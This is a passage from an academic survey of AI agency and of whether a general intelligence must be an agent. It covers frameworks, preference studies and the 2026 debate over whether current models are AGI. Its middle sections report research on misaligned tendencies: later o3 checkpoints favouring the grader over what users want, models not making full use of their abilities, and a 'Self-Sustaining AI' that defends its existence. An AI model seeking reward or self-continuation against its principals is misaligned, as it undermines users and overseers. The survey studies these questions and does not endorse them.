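In "Understanding Artificial Agency" (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung describes a system's agency using five properties that can vary separately. The table applies them to two of the test systems from the introduction. The ratings are rough illustrations and are not Dung's.

| Property | Question-only language model | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Disputed | High during a task |
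| Autonomy | Low, as it waits for each question | Medium, as it works alone for hours but starts on request |
| Direct impact on the world | Low, as a person must act on its answers | Medium, as it changes files and runs programs |
| Long-term planning | Low, as it can write a plan but not follow one | Medium, as it revises its plan when a test fails |
| Acting for reasons | Disputed | Disputed |

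Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy depends on how much a system can change its environment and how much that environment matters, so a system with limited powers scores 1 in a simulation and 3 in the physical world. Goal complexity rises from a single goal that the system pursues directly to many subgoals that it must balance and put in order.

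| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Claude with tools scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on everything except generality, which suggests that a system can become more of an agent without becoming more general. But the scores are informed judgements, and some are hard to follow. A 3 for goal complexity requires breaking a complex goal into subgoals, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also write that ChatGPT-3.5 lacks the reasoning to do this when a goal is complex enough. Because they count generality as a dimension of agency, a more general system automatically gets a higher agency profile, which makes the link between agency and general intelligence partly a matter of definition.

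None of the four systems scores 5 for goal complexity. That level requires a system to generate its own goals without limit and to interpret vague objectives, which are different abilities. An agent asked to "make the website better" has to decide what counts as better, but it is still working on an assigned goal.

### Acting for reasons

Dung's fifth property, acting for reasons, comes closest to the question of whether the goal explains the behaviour. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in "Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency" (2024) that learning from reward can provide a basis for it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

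1. A system that learns from reward changes how it acts according to what its earlier actions led to.
2. After training, it acts as it does because acting that way brought reward. This history gives it a minimal form of agency.
3. Some of these systems also have a model of their environment and use it to look ahead. They choose an action because they predict its result and give that result a high value.
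4. The prediction and the value then do the work that a reason does when a person acts, so it is fair to say that such a system acts for reasons.

Psychologists use an experiment with rats to tell these two forms of agency apart. A rat learns to press a lever for sugar. Away from the lever, the experimenters then pair the sugar with illness so that the rat comes to dislike it. If the rat presses much less as soon as it returns to the lever, it had been pressing to get the sugar. If it carries on, it had been pressing out of habit. DeepMind's Atari network resembles the rat with the habit, because the value it gives each joystick move summarises past rewards and changes only with more training. A program that searches ahead, as AlphaZero does, can behave like the rat that pressed to get the sugar, because its search leads it to a different action once it gives a result a lower value.

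Butlin's argument does not cover a model that has learned only to predict text, because its predictions during training had no effect on what came next. It applies better to current coding agents, which companies also train by rewarding them for completing tasks. Many of these agents write out what they expect a change to do before they make it, which looks like searching ahead, though the written reasoning may not be what determines the action. The argument does not identify what an agent's goal is. The CoinRun agent was trained with rewards for reaching the coin, but it still ran past it.

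List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes a test that doesn't depend on how a system learned. A system has free will if it acts towards goals on the basis of beliefs and desires, it has more than one possible action to choose from, and its beliefs and desires control what it does. Here, a belief represents how things are, and a desire represents a state to be achieved or a ranking of such states. To find out whether a system has beliefs and desires, we ask whether explaining it in these terms is clearly better than explaining it without them.

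A belief or desire controls an action if the system would not have acted that way without it, and would have acted the same way with it in similar circumstances. Suppose the coding agent edits a file called "prices" because its search found the discount there. Its information about where the discount is controls the edit if the agent would have edited "orders" had the search led there, and would still have edited "prices" if the shop sold shoes instead of books.

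This is Dennett's intentional stance with two changes. List treats the usefulness of describing a system as an agent only as evidence that it is one. He also sets a stricter standard. He excludes the thermostat and also the chess computer, one of Dennett's main examples, because a fixed rule that takes each position to the next explains the chess computer equally well. In practice, nobody can use such a rule to predict a strong chess program's moves without repeating its calculations, so it is doubtful that the two explanations are equally good.

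Critics might reply that a language model has no beliefs, because it gives different answers to different users. List cites the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that accurate internal representations may help a model predict text. He also cites an experiment in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found individual artificial neurons that reliably encoded places and dates. This is some evidence of beliefs, but weaker evidence of desires. List sets out criteria and does not claim that any existing system meets them.

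### Goals from outside

The opposing view is that a purpose set by someone else is never the system's own. In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rehak (2025) argues that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, alternatives, a conscious decision and ultimately responsibility. He sees AI systems as complex tools whose makers set their purposes and modify them when they fail, and he says that calling them agents diverts attention from the companies responsible. When ChatGPT answers the same question differently on two occasions, the difference comes from randomness its developers built in, not from a choice it made.

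Rehak's claim that internal representations are entirely absent is hard to reconcile with Gurnee and Tegmark's result. List replies to the point about fixed rules that a system can have alternatives when we describe it by its beliefs and goals, even if its circuits allow only one outcome. We treat people this way without first settling whether their neurons obey fixed laws. Neither reply addresses the objection that the purposes come from outside.

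*Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) offers one explanation, drawn from biology, of what the systems are missing. A bacterium continually produces itself and keeps itself distinct from its surroundings, so things can go well or badly for it, whatever anyone else wants. People maintain their habits as well as their bodies in a similar way, and a person's tasks belong to a network of interests and plans that ultimately preserves who she is. A coding agent has nothing comparable at stake when it repairs the discount. The account does not rule out machine agency in principle, since the self-maintaining process need not be metabolism.

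In *Critique of Agent Model*, Xing, Deng and Hou (2026) instead distinguish "agentic" systems, whose abilities come from workflows that engineers have built around them, from "agentive" systems, whose abilities arise within them. They argue that genuine agency requires five structures to be inside the system: goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning. The coding agent would do poorly by this standard, since its goal comes from the user, much of its memory belongs to the scaffold and its network does not learn from the job. Downes (2026) quotes their description of a fuller kind of agent, which would keep updating its own parameters from both real experience and experience it had simulated. When announcing the paper, Deng described the aim as "models that can harness themselves".

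OpenClaw, which is open source, is an extreme example of an agentic system. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes how it keeps an agent's identity, personality and memory in text files that anyone with access can edit. One file describes how the agent appears to the world. Any language model can run on these files, so an owner can change either the model or the identity without changing the other. *Position* (2025) argues that people wrongly treat language-model agents as normal agents, although it is unclear what makes one of them the same agent from one occasion to the next.

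We can test these standards by applying them to people. Our hunger came from outside us, and so did many of our ambitions, which we got from parents and teachers. Employers set most of our tasks. Even the sense of being a self may come partly from outside. *Autoreflection* cites a tradition in developmental psychology, going back to Lev Vygotsky, which holds that children form an "I" because others name them, speak to them and hold them accountable. If goals that came from outside were not our own, we would have hardly any goals of our own.

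People also keep parts of their minds outside their heads. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he looks up a museum's address and walks there, the goal of seeing the exhibition is still his. Something stored in a file can therefore still be the agent's own.

What a system can do with a goal after receiving it seems to matter more. A woman who studies medicine because her mother wants her to may later find that she likes the work and continue for her own reasons, or she may give it up and become a baker. Chai and Railton suggest that being able to revise final goals is useful because agents with fixed responses adapt less well when circumstances change. A coding agent can revise its subgoals and sometimes refuse a request, but in normal use it does not replace its final goal, for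 example by abandoning a repair to design a game.

The same comparison shows a gap in the distinction that Xing and colleagues draw. A company could train a network until its goal, memory and planning habits were all internal, but the goal would not be self-set, because the company would have chosen it.

### How fully models use their abilities

An agent can fail at an assigned goal because it lacks the ability or because it does not make full use of the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two, which the mathematical measures of goal-directedness described earlier do not do. Their measure is

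GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means that the model made full use of its abilities, however limited they are, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Choosing at random gives an average of 15 centimetres, full use of the model's abilities should give 19, and the model reaches 18. It gained 3 of the 4 centimetres available above chance, so its score is 0.75.

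The experiments took place in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10 percent. For an 8-centimetre block, that is about 0.8 centimetres, and averaging 16 readings reduces it to about 0.2. To estimate each model's ability, Everitt and colleagues first tested it on the parts of the task separately, such as finding the height of a single block. They then simulated how well the model would do on the whole task if it made only the errors it had made on the parts.

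They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Three of its five readings were above 10 centimetres, the greatest height a block could have, and the towers it built were not the best possible.

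The models ranked similarly across tasks, and the ranking roughly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the measure captures a lasting tendency of a model. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed better when told to "really go for it", but still well below what its abilities allowed, and it performed worse when told that its answer did not matter.

One explanation is that the models were also pursuing something else. Companies may train them to keep answers short or finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block 16 times. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to the way people and animals save energy. A low score therefore shows that the assigned goal does not fully control the model's behaviour, but not that the model has no goals. The models are also old, and agents that can complete a week's work would probably do better with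 five blocks.

### Whether models have preferences

Mantas Mazeika and co-authors looked for goals that nobody had put in the prompt. In "Utility Engineering" (2025), they gave models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes and asked which one the model would prefer. They then looked for a set of utilities, one for each outcome, that would predict the choices. Because a model does not always answer the same way, each utility has an average, μ, and a variance, σ². The predicted chance of preferring outcome *x* to outcome *y* is

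P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ turns a distance into a probability by using the bell curve. If the averages are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 percent of the time.

Larger models fitted this pattern better. Cycles like the one that cost the picture-trading program its money became rare, falling below 1 percent in the largest models. When a question did not offer a fixed pair of options, the largest models named the outcome with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time. Some models had preferences that no developer is likely to have wanted. GPT-4o, for instance, appeared to value lives in some countries much more than lives in others.

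Critics doubt that such answers reveal stable preferences. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how models respond to surveys of cultural values and found that the apparent preferences shifted considerably when they presented the questions differently. A forced choice can also make a model appear to have a preference it lacks. A model that regards two lives as equally valuable still has to answer "A" or "B", and something trivial may decide which. Mazeika and co-authors asked each question with the options in both orders to cancel out a bias towards the first one. They also found similar rankings after rewording and translation, so the rankings are unlikely to be pure noise. But a model that predicts human text well might give a consistent ranking simply because the text contains one.

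A ranking also does not show that a model would do anything to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) calls the step from a model's answers to an agent's behaviour "scaffold-generalization" and argues that nobody has justified it. An agent receives different inputs from a model answering a questionnaire, produces tool requests instead of opinions, interacts with an environment over many steps and may process information differently as a result. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported such a gap, in which a model did something during a test that it often called harmful when researchers asked about it separately.

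### Consistent errors and scattered ones

If a capable model steadily pursued a wrong goal, its mistakes should all point in the same direction. In "The Hot Mess of AI" (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues tested this by giving models the same task many times and splitting their error into bias and variance. Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. Incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. In an invented example, the right answer is 10 and each model answers four times.

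| Answers | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 11, 15, 11, 15 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |
| 8, 12, 8, 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The researchers tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but often equally or less coherent on hard ones. The team also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a curve. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which means they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

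Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence supports this for long and difficult tasks, but incoherence is a proportion, which can mislead. The last model in the table, for example, has the highest incoherence but is also the most accurate. Bias doesn't prove that a model has a wrong goal, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably just has a false belief about chemistry.

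The two experiments measure different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that larger models have more coherent preferences. A person can have consistent opinions about what matters in life and still make different mistakes on her tax return every year.

### Pleasing the grader

During training, a grader scores a model's work, and it usually rewards what users and developers also want. In those cases, a model that aims to satisfy its grader behaves just like one that aims to help. In "Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs" (July 2026), Højmark and co-authors from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated these two aims. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run without safety training, and taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. They then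 observed which behavior it chose.

Later versions sided more with the grader. Every version had received such teaching, so the teaching alone cannot easily explain the difference. More likely, learning from reward had made the later versions more inclined to do whatever they believed would score well. The experiment is better evidence of a goal than a preference survey, because the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader and its behaviour changed accordingly. In List's terms, a belief was making the difference to an action. But the experiment covers one training run, and because the model lacked safety training, the results do not show how strong the tendency is in models the public can use.

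### Goals that nobody assigned

The block-building experiment and most of the tasks in "The Hot Mess of AI" involve assigned goals. They show that models pursue such goals imperfectly, sometimes holding back effort and sometimes acting inconsistently. The preference survey and the grader experiment examine tendencies that no user requested. These tendencies are by-products of training, like the habit of running right in CoinRun, rather than goals the models set for themselves.

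A test of whether a system sets its own goals has to give it a chance to act unprompted. In *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, Presgraves (2026) proposes removing every prompt, schedule and outside event, then observing whether the system still does anything that comes from its own internal state. He scores systems from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, once while they work for a user and once while they are idle.

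| System | Working | Idle |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, a coding agent | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Manus, a general task agent | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Hermes, a general task agent | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Airi, a companion program | 3.71 | 3.86 |

Everything the three task agents did while idle came from schedules, such as a nightly routine in which Hermes tries to improve itself. Only Airi remained active without any trigger. But the result for Airi is weak evidence, because Presgraves built it and was the only person who scored it. He also scored it after using it for about eleven months, while he scored the other systems from documents and their observed behaviour as products. The result for the task agents is more believable, because their makers designed them to wait for instructions.

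It is also unclear how much passing the test would show. Presgraves allows a system to have an internal clock that wakes it up, provided that the clock doesn't determine what it does next. An engineer could add such a clock to a coding agent in an afternoon, along with an instruction to do whatever seems worthwhile. If the agent then began to write a game, the engineer would have told it to find a goal, but not which one. A harder test, suggested by the example of the woman who gave up medicine for baking, is whether the agent would still be working on the game a month later and could abandon it for its own reasons. None of the four experiments on language models tested for this.

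## The dispute up to 2026: must a general intelligence be an agent?

Whether an AGI must be able to set its own goals depends on the definition. The 2007 book that popularised the term required "autonomous self-control", as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues note in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). Shane Legg, who suggested the book's title, has since co-written two AGI frameworks at DeepMind, neither of which requires a particular level of autonomy.

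### How five definitions treat agency

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI reserves the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most work of economic value. Autonomy is a separate condition from performance, so a system that gave better advice than any lawyer or engineer but waited for each question would not qualify. The Charter does not specify who must set the goals. Since people do most paid work for an employer, goals assigned by others are probably enough.

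Under François Chollet's 2019 definition, a system is more intelligent the less experience and built-in knowledge it needs to become skilled at unfamiliar tasks. If two players with equally little relevant knowledge reach the same strength at a new board game, one after 50 games and the other after five million, they are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent. In Chollet's original test, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A system that only answers questions can attempt this, but the games in the later version, ARC-AGI-3, also require the player to explore.

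DeepMind's 2023 framework, *Position: Levels of AGI*, rates systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. A "Competent AGI" must do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. A separate six-level scale covers autonomy, from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to "AI as an Agent". Meredith Ringel Morris and her co-authors hold that greater ability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but that designers and users decide which level to use. They still require some abilities that matter to agents, such as learning new skills and recognising when to ask for help.

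The 2026 framework by Burnell and colleagues divides general intelligence into ten faculties, from perception to social cognition. One of them, executive functions, includes setting goals, planning and suppressing habits that get in the way. Another, generation, includes operating a computer and using tools. A system that outscored most adults on nine faculties but lagged behind on executive functions would not match the generality of human intelligence. But Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, which they call its "propensities". A system could therefore get full marks for setting goals even if it only ever set them when asked.

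In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They adapt tests of human intelligence to cover ten domains, each worth 10 percent of the total score. Planning is one of five abilities within a single domain, on-the-spot reasoning. A system that could not plan might still score over 90 percent, although only 100 percent counts as AGI. They use a separate term, "Self-Sustaining AI", for a system that could run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, and they think it could arrive before or after AGI.

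The table applies these definitions to the four test systems from the introduction. The verdicts on chess programs, ChatGPT and GPT-5 come from the papers, and the others are inferences from the wording.

| Definition | Thermostat | Chess program | Question-only language model | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | No, as it does one job | No, as it outperforms people at one game | No, as it waits for every question | Only if it can also do most other paid work |
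| Chollet | No intelligence, as it learns nothing | Little or none, as even AlphaZero needed millions of games | Some, if a few examples are enough to teach it a new task | Probably more, as it can also try things and see what happens |
| Levels of AGI | Not AI, like a calculator | "Superhuman Narrow AI" | "Emerging AGI" in 2023, and higher if it matches skilled adults on most tasks | Same scale, with its autonomy rated separately |
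| Ten faculties | Fails nearly all | Plans well, but only in chess | Weak at using tools and at keeping what it learns | Better at using tools, but may still fail to keep what it learns |
| Ten domains | About 0% | About 0% | 57% for GPT-5 in 2025, with nothing for storing new memories | Similar, unless notes in files count as memory |

All five definitions exclude the thermostat and the chess program for their lack of range, so pursuing a goal is not enough under any of them. Only the Charter excludes the question-only model for not acting on its own. The frameworks based on faculties and domains rate it lower on abilities that an agent would use, especially lasting memory. Hendrycks and colleagues regard a very long record of the conversation as a workaround that hides the lack of long-term memory, which suggests that they would give a coding agent little credit for its notes.

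Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under Chollet's definition, DeepMind's levels or the ten domains. It could not be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so the details are tentative, but the table above shows similar disagreement. More test results would not remove this disagreement, because the definitions measure different things.

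### Carrying out a project

A definition that doesn't mention agency may still imply it. The simplest argument for this starts from the range of things people do:

1. A general intelligence can do most of the cognitive tasks that people can do.
2. Many of these tasks are projects, such as running a police investigation or keeping a small shop in business through a bad winter.
3. Carrying out a project means acting, noticing what happens and changing the plan, for the sake of an aim that may last for months.
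4. Anything that can do this is able to act as an agent.

The best reply to the claim that a general intelligence must be an agent is that one party can do the thinking while another does the acting. Suppose a detective with no talent tells an oracle every evening what happened that day, asks what to do the next day and does exactly that. If he solves the case, the oracle deserves the credit for the thinking, although it never acted on its own initiative.

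But the oracle depends on the detective more than it seems to. A talented detective would notice a witness hesitating before naming a street, but this one does not, so the oracle never receives the clue. We could give the oracle a camera and let it direct the interview through an earpiece, but then it perceives, chooses the actions and follows the case from day to day, while the detective does little more than carry out its instructions. The argument therefore gives good reason to think that a general intelligence needs the abilities a project requires, but it does not show that the system must use them unasked or have goals of its own.

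A person can lack these abilities and still do well on intelligence tests. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient, EVR, who had lost part of the front of his brain in an operation to remove a tumour. His IQ was still around 130, and he could reason well about imaginary social problems. Yet he went bankrupt, lost one job after another and could spend hours deciding where to eat. Most people would call EVR intelligent, but under the framework of Burnell and colleagues he would have a serious weakness in executive functions, and a machine with the same profile would fall short of human generality.

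### Choosing what to observe

Another argument concerns learning. Suppose a baker's loaves stopped rising in March, when she changed both her yeast and her oven. Her records cannot show which change is to blame, however carefully she studies them, because she made both at once. She could find out by baking one loaf with the old yeast in the new oven. The general argument is:

1. A general intelligence can master things that nobody has explained to it.
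2. The observations it already has will often fit several explanations.
3. To decide between them, it must choose a new observation and bring it about.
4. Doing this for the sake of an answer is a form of agency.

However, an oracle could tell the baker which loaf to bake. Choosing the experiment takes intelligence, but the baker can do the physical work. A learner can also rely on experiments that other people have already done, as GPT-3 did when it learned from their writing.

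Some evidence suggests that a learner must act for itself. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for sessions in a carousel. One kitten in each pair walked, and its movements carried the other round in a gondola, so both saw much the same things. The walking kittens learned to put out their paws when a surface approached and to avoid a steep drop. The carried kittens did neither until they had been free to move in the light for two days. This supports the construction claim, that building a general intelligence requires agency, but only for skills that link sight to movement, and it is much weaker evidence about learning subjects such as history or tax law.

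The argument is stronger if we accept Chollet's definition of intelligence, because a learner that can't test its guesses will often need far more data to reach the same skill, which makes it less intelligent by his measure. But this only shows that agency helps intelligence, not that it is necessary.

### Thinking as a search

An oracle might have to be an agent even if it never affects anything outside itself. If a proof has twelve steps and each step offers ten possibilities, there are a trillion sequences to consider. This suggests the following argument:

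1. Hard problems allow many more lines of thought than any system can follow.
2. To solve one, a system must choose a promising line, notice when it fails and try another.
3. A system that does this is pursuing subgoals and adapting to results, as agents do.
4. Anything that can answer hard questions is therefore already an agent.

This resembles Gwern's argument that a system thinks better if it controls its own computation. One example is OpenAI's computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Someone who saw only the question and the proof could have taken the system for an oracle.

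A critic can accept all this and reply that it makes the conclusion rather weak. The Logic Theorist chose and abandoned lines of reasoning in 1956, yet it was not generally intelligent and had no goal beyond its proof. The introduction also defined an agent as something that acts on its surroundings, and a system's own half-finished calculations are not obviously part of its surroundings. Still, Burnell and colleagues include this kind of self-direction in their list of faculties, such as the ability to stop studying what one has already learned well, so by their standard a general intelligence needs it, whether or not we call it agency.

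### Something at stake

Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, makes a much more demanding case. It can be put in four steps:

1. A system has goals of its own only if it matters to the system what happens.
2. Things matter to living creatures because they depend on their surroundings and must keep themselves alive.
3. A machine without this dependence serves only its makers' goals, so the intelligence it shows is really theirs.
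4. A truly general and autonomous AI would therefore have to be something like an organism.

Bruiger does not recommend building one, because it would have a will of its own and might be impossible to control. The philosopher Alva Noë draws a similar conclusion about existing machines. Daily Philosophy's *The Myth of Thinking Machines* quotes him as saying that any intelligence associated with pencils, maps or calculators belongs to their users and inventors.

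The third step is hard to accept for systems that learn. AlphaZero's engineers deserve credit for building a system that could learn to beat Stockfish, but they could not have beaten Stockfish themselves, so it is odd to credit them with the system's chess ability.

Having a life at stake also has little to do with range of abilities. Bruiger defines biological intelligence as the ability to survive and accepts that every living species is smart enough for its niche, so by that standard a bacterium does as well as a mathematician. A dying mathematician who no longer cares whether she lives can still prove a theorem. Bruiger could reply that she acquired her abilities during a life in which things mattered to her. That may be true, but it supports a claim about how intelligence develops, not about what it is.

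### The three requirements of Kugele and Franklin

In their 2020 paper, Kugele and Franklin argue that a general intelligence must be cognitive and intentional as well as autonomous. A cognitive agent can think about things it is not currently sensing, for instance by planning or remembering. They say that thermostats and Brooks's robots cannot do this. An intentional agent, in their technical sense, can connect its internal representations with the things they stand for. They borrow the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's example of someone who tries to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols and never to the things they stand for.

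Their example of a system that fails this last requirement is BERT, a 2018 language model. It trained on more than three billion words and did better than human experts on some language tasks, but they conclude that it did not understand its sentences. To understand them, it would have needed images, sounds or other experience of what the words refer to. Many language models now take in images and sound, so they have come closer to meeting this requirement. But the requirement has little to do with agency, because an oracle with a camera could meet it too.

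As with autonomy, they argue from disorders. Reduced cognition makes people impulsive or short-sighted, and reduced intentionality makes them disoriented or delusional. The inference is no stronger here. A fish with damaged gills will suffocate, but whales live in the sea without gills, and a differently built mind might likewise depend on something else.

Kugele and Franklin are more persuasive when they argue directly that a system confined to the present moment could not solve varied problems in a complex environment. The theorem of Richens and colleagues, that agents able to reach enough long-term goals must contain a world model, supports this argument. But both the argument and the theorem start with a system that already acts in an environment, so neither shows that a general intelligence must be an agent.

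### The Oracle of Delphi

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, makes the opposite case. Chen, Belkin and two colleagues, who work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science, argue that current language models are generally intelligent. They define general intelligence in the usual way, as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They say it does not have to be perfect, resemble human intelligence or cover everything, since no person can do everything either.

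Chen and his co-authors judged machines by their behaviour, as we judge other people. In an account of the article for the University of California, Johnson describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation and literacy. In a 2025 Turing test, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The next level includes gold medals in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and his co-authors held that the best models had reached the first two levels, and that this is more than we require of other people.

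Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes writers who answer the objection that language models lack the agency needed for general intelligence. They concede that the models do not form independent goals, and that even coding agents usually start work only when a user asks. But they hold that "intelligence does not require autonomy", and compare the models to an Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately but only when consulted. They suggest that we tend to assume intelligence and autonomy belong together because people have both. In their view, autonomy matters for moral responsibility rather than for intelligence.

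The comparison is a good argument against the constitutive claim, that agency is part of what general intelligence is. If a system could explain any proof, diagnose any illness and find the flaw in any plan, it would be strange to call it unintelligent because it only answered when asked. The comparison is a weaker argument against the claim that a system needs agency to have such abilities, because the imagined oracle already has every answer, while a real system often lacks the answer and may need an experiment to get it.

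An accurate answer may also fall short of what we expect from an intelligent adviser. According to Herodotus, the oracle told King Croesus that if he attacked Persia he would destroy a great empire. He attacked, and the empire he destroyed was his own. A more useful oracle would have worked out what Croesus wanted to know and warned him. To do that, it would have needed to understand his goals without having any ambitions of its own.

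### The published criticisms

Will Conner, one of the philosophers who responded at Daily Nous, found the article's treatment of agency much too short. He thinks it plausible that a general intelligence must transfer knowledge between fields, form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively. If so, language models are not generally intelligent. He adds that the article denies that autonomy is constitutive of intelligence, when it should answer the view that autonomy is necessary for it. This complaint is fair, and it matches the introduction's distinction between the constitutive and necessity claims. But Conner does not argue for his three conditions. The condition about forming new goals is the one in dispute, and a system can adapt to an unfamiliar situation by forming new subgoals for an assigned goal.

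Chen and his co-authors also deny that intelligence requires a body. They cite an alien who communicates by radio, a brain in a vat, and Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Conner points out that Hawking had a body and directed his own life, so he is a poor example of a mind without either. Daniel Story finds it inconsistent that they define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet accuse critics of bias towards humans for including control of the body. Chen and his co-authors could reply that moving one's limbs is not a cognitive task, but then they would need a principled way to separate the cognitive part of cooking a meal from the rest.

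*Turing cycles* (2026) makes the related complaint that the authors slip from discussing general intelligence to using the term AGI. The shift could matter for agency because some well-known definitions of AGI, such as OpenAI's, require autonomy, while the ordinary phrase "general intelligence" does not.

Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, accuses the article of begging the question. He distinguishes what it would be for AI to be intelligent from how we could find out whether it is. Tim Maudlin's objection at Daily Nous concerns the second question. He argues that a large enough table of ready-made replies could pass any typed test without being intelligent, so behaviour alone cannot settle the matter. If we know that a shop sells wax fruit, we should look more closely before concluding that one of its apples grew on a tree. Similarly, we should take into account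 that engineers built language models to produce human-sounding text.

Maudlin is right that how a system produces its answers is relevant. But nobody has built such a lookup table, and it would need an entry for every possible conversation. When a real system of manageable size solves new problems, we can be confident that it isn't looking up the answers, though we still have to find out what it does instead.

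In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that engineers designed language models to predict tokens, and that this mechanism is enough to explain their behaviour without supposing that they are intelligent. The workings of the human mind, by contrast, are still partly unexplained. In his view, to show that a machine is intelligent, one would need evidence that its known mechanism cannot fully account for what it does.

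This standard seems impossible to meet. Explaining human behaviour completely in terms of brain cells would not show that people are unintelligent. "It predicts tokens" also leaves out most of the explanation, such as how a particular network solves a particular equation. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, says that researchers still lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities arose.

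The article also conflicts with Chollet's definition. The article argues that language models' need for vast amounts of data does not count against their intelligence, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. Chollet would agree that the two play equally well, but would say that the faster learner showed more intelligence. The dispute about whether learning requires action therefore matters much more on his definition than on the article's.

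### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi asks the reverse question, whether an agent must be intelligent. In "AI as Agency Without Intelligence" (2023), he argues that AI can act successfully without the intelligence a person would need to act in the same way. A dishwasher cleans plates without understanding them. It succeeds partly because engineers gave it an environment that suits it, a closed box with racks and jets of water. Floridi thinks language models likewise process text successfully without understanding it.

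If Floridi is right, making AI systems more capable agents will not make them intelligent. His account fits the Atari network, which played Breakout superbly and could do nothing else. It fits the coding agent less well, because nobody had arranged the shop's files for it and it had to find the cause of the wrong discount itself. Floridi could reply that software is an unusually convenient environment, since everything is text and a test reveals each mistake.

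In *Nature*, Chen and his co-authors agree with Floridi that agency and intelligence can exist separately, but they disagree with him about which one language models have. Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of "intelligence". Floridi requires understanding, while Chen and his co-authors infer intelligence from broad and skilled performance.

### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, offer a more practical reason to separate autonomy from ability. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to work without involving its user, and distinguish five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

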